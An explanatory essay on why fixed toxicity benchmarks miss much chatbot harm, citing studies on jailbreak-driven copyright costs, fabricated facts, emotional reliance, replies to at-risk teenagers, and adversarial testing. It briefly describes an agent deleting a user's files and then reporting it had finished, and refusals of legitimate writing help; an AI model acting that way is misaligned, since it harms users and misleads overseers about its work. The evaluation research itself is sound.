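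When a harm has a monetary cost, researchers can at least try to estimate the total from a failure rate. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright claims against a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply 3.6 million queries a year by the share that are jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the benchmark failure rate (0.6%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), and average damages (about $31,600), which gives roughly $14,000 a year. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is probably too high because the 1% includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright. Nobody has a figure for toxic text comparable to the average damages.

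### Harm without toxic words

Much of the harm a chatbot can do involves no rude language. Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in GPT-5.2's real replies at a rate of 268 per 100,000, about 15 times the rate of hateful content. The two aren't equally serious, and most invented facts probably do little damage. But a false statement about a drug dose could do more damage than an insult, and a toxicity classifier would not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

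Emotional dependence is even harder for a toxicity test to detect, because the replies that encourage it are likely to be warm. OpenAI's graders flagged 32 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for emotional reliance, compared with 13 for the previous model. The replay of earlier conversations had predicted 11, so even a method based on real use missed the increase.

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark for another kind of harm, inadequate replies to American teenagers with mental health problems. They estimate that each month about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in which teenagers mention injuring themselves receive replies with too little empathy or understanding. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly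 because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are estimates of exposure, not counts of injured people, and they depend on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such help. Even so, two models with the same failure rate can differ greatly in their effect on the public.

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, can do harm through their actions. An agent might delete a user's files and then politely report that it has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a separate test of whether the model avoids accidentally destroying data. Public conversations do little to help predict such failures. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, predictions from WildChat were about 37 times less accurate for the six categories most closely related to agents than for the rest.

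Welbl and colleagues point out that a model can perpetuate stereotypes in ways that show up only statistically, across many outputs. If a model made the criminal in its stories an immigrant twice as often as the facts warranted, each story could still be inoffensive and the toxic rate could be zero.

### Toxic words without harm

Toxic wording is also common in text that harms nobody. Zeng and colleagues searched for hostile phrases in users' messages and had a language model check a sample of the matches. Only 11.5% of the matches for profanity, and 1.3% of those for hatred of a group, were hostile towards the chatbot. The rest included quotations, fiction, translation requests and text that users wanted classified. After correcting for false matches, they lowered their estimate of the share of messages in which users mistreat the chatbot from 3.0% to 0.9%.

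Chatbots' replies probably raise the same problem, because people often use chatbots to write. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, about 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing. A novelist may need help writing a convincing bully, and someone answering a racist post may want a draft that quotes it. Refusing both requests would lower a model's toxic rate but leave both people worse off.

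A judge would have to know who is speaking, to whom and why in order to tell these cases apart. A 20-token continuation does not always contain enough information to show whether "get out of my country" is a threat or a line of dialogue.

### What a fixed test is good for

The test still has some use despite these problems. Welbl and colleagues, among its more careful critics, call automatic scoring a cheap first indication of toxicity but insist that human judgement must ultimately define the benefit.

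When failures are rare, challenging prompts let a tester find them by grading far fewer replies. A tester would have to grade about 100,000 of GPT-5.4's ordinary replies to find 39 hateful ones. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, where the model failed 5.7% of the time, the tester would find as many failures in about 700 replies. A small company or a university group can grade 700 replies for every new version of a model, and can do it without using anyone's private conversations.

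A fixed set of prompts also makes it easier to tell whether the model caused a rise in toxicity. When hateful replies become more common in use, the cause may be the model, its instructions or a change in what people ask. But if a new version produces more toxic text on the same prompts under the same settings, and the increase is larger than chance would explain, the cause is almost certainly the model. Kini and colleagues found this way that training models to reason had unintentionally made them more toxic.

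Adversarial prompts can also reveal failures too rare to turn up in samples of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it, but a tester who suspects the weakness can write prompts aimed at it.

Some evidence suggests that models rank similarly on difficult tests and in ordinary conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used a GPT-5.4 judge to look for any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models with both kinds of result, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect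 general model quality, and neither method focuses on toxicity. Still, the agreement suggests that behaviour under pressure is at least somewhat related to behaviour in everyday use.

A high toxic rate is also easier to interpret than a low one, if people have confirmed a sample of the judge's labels. A low rate may mean that the model is safe, that the prompts are out of date, or that the judge misses the kind of abuse the model produces. If a model responds with abuse to a third of the prompts on a public list, anyone who copies the list can get abuse from it too.
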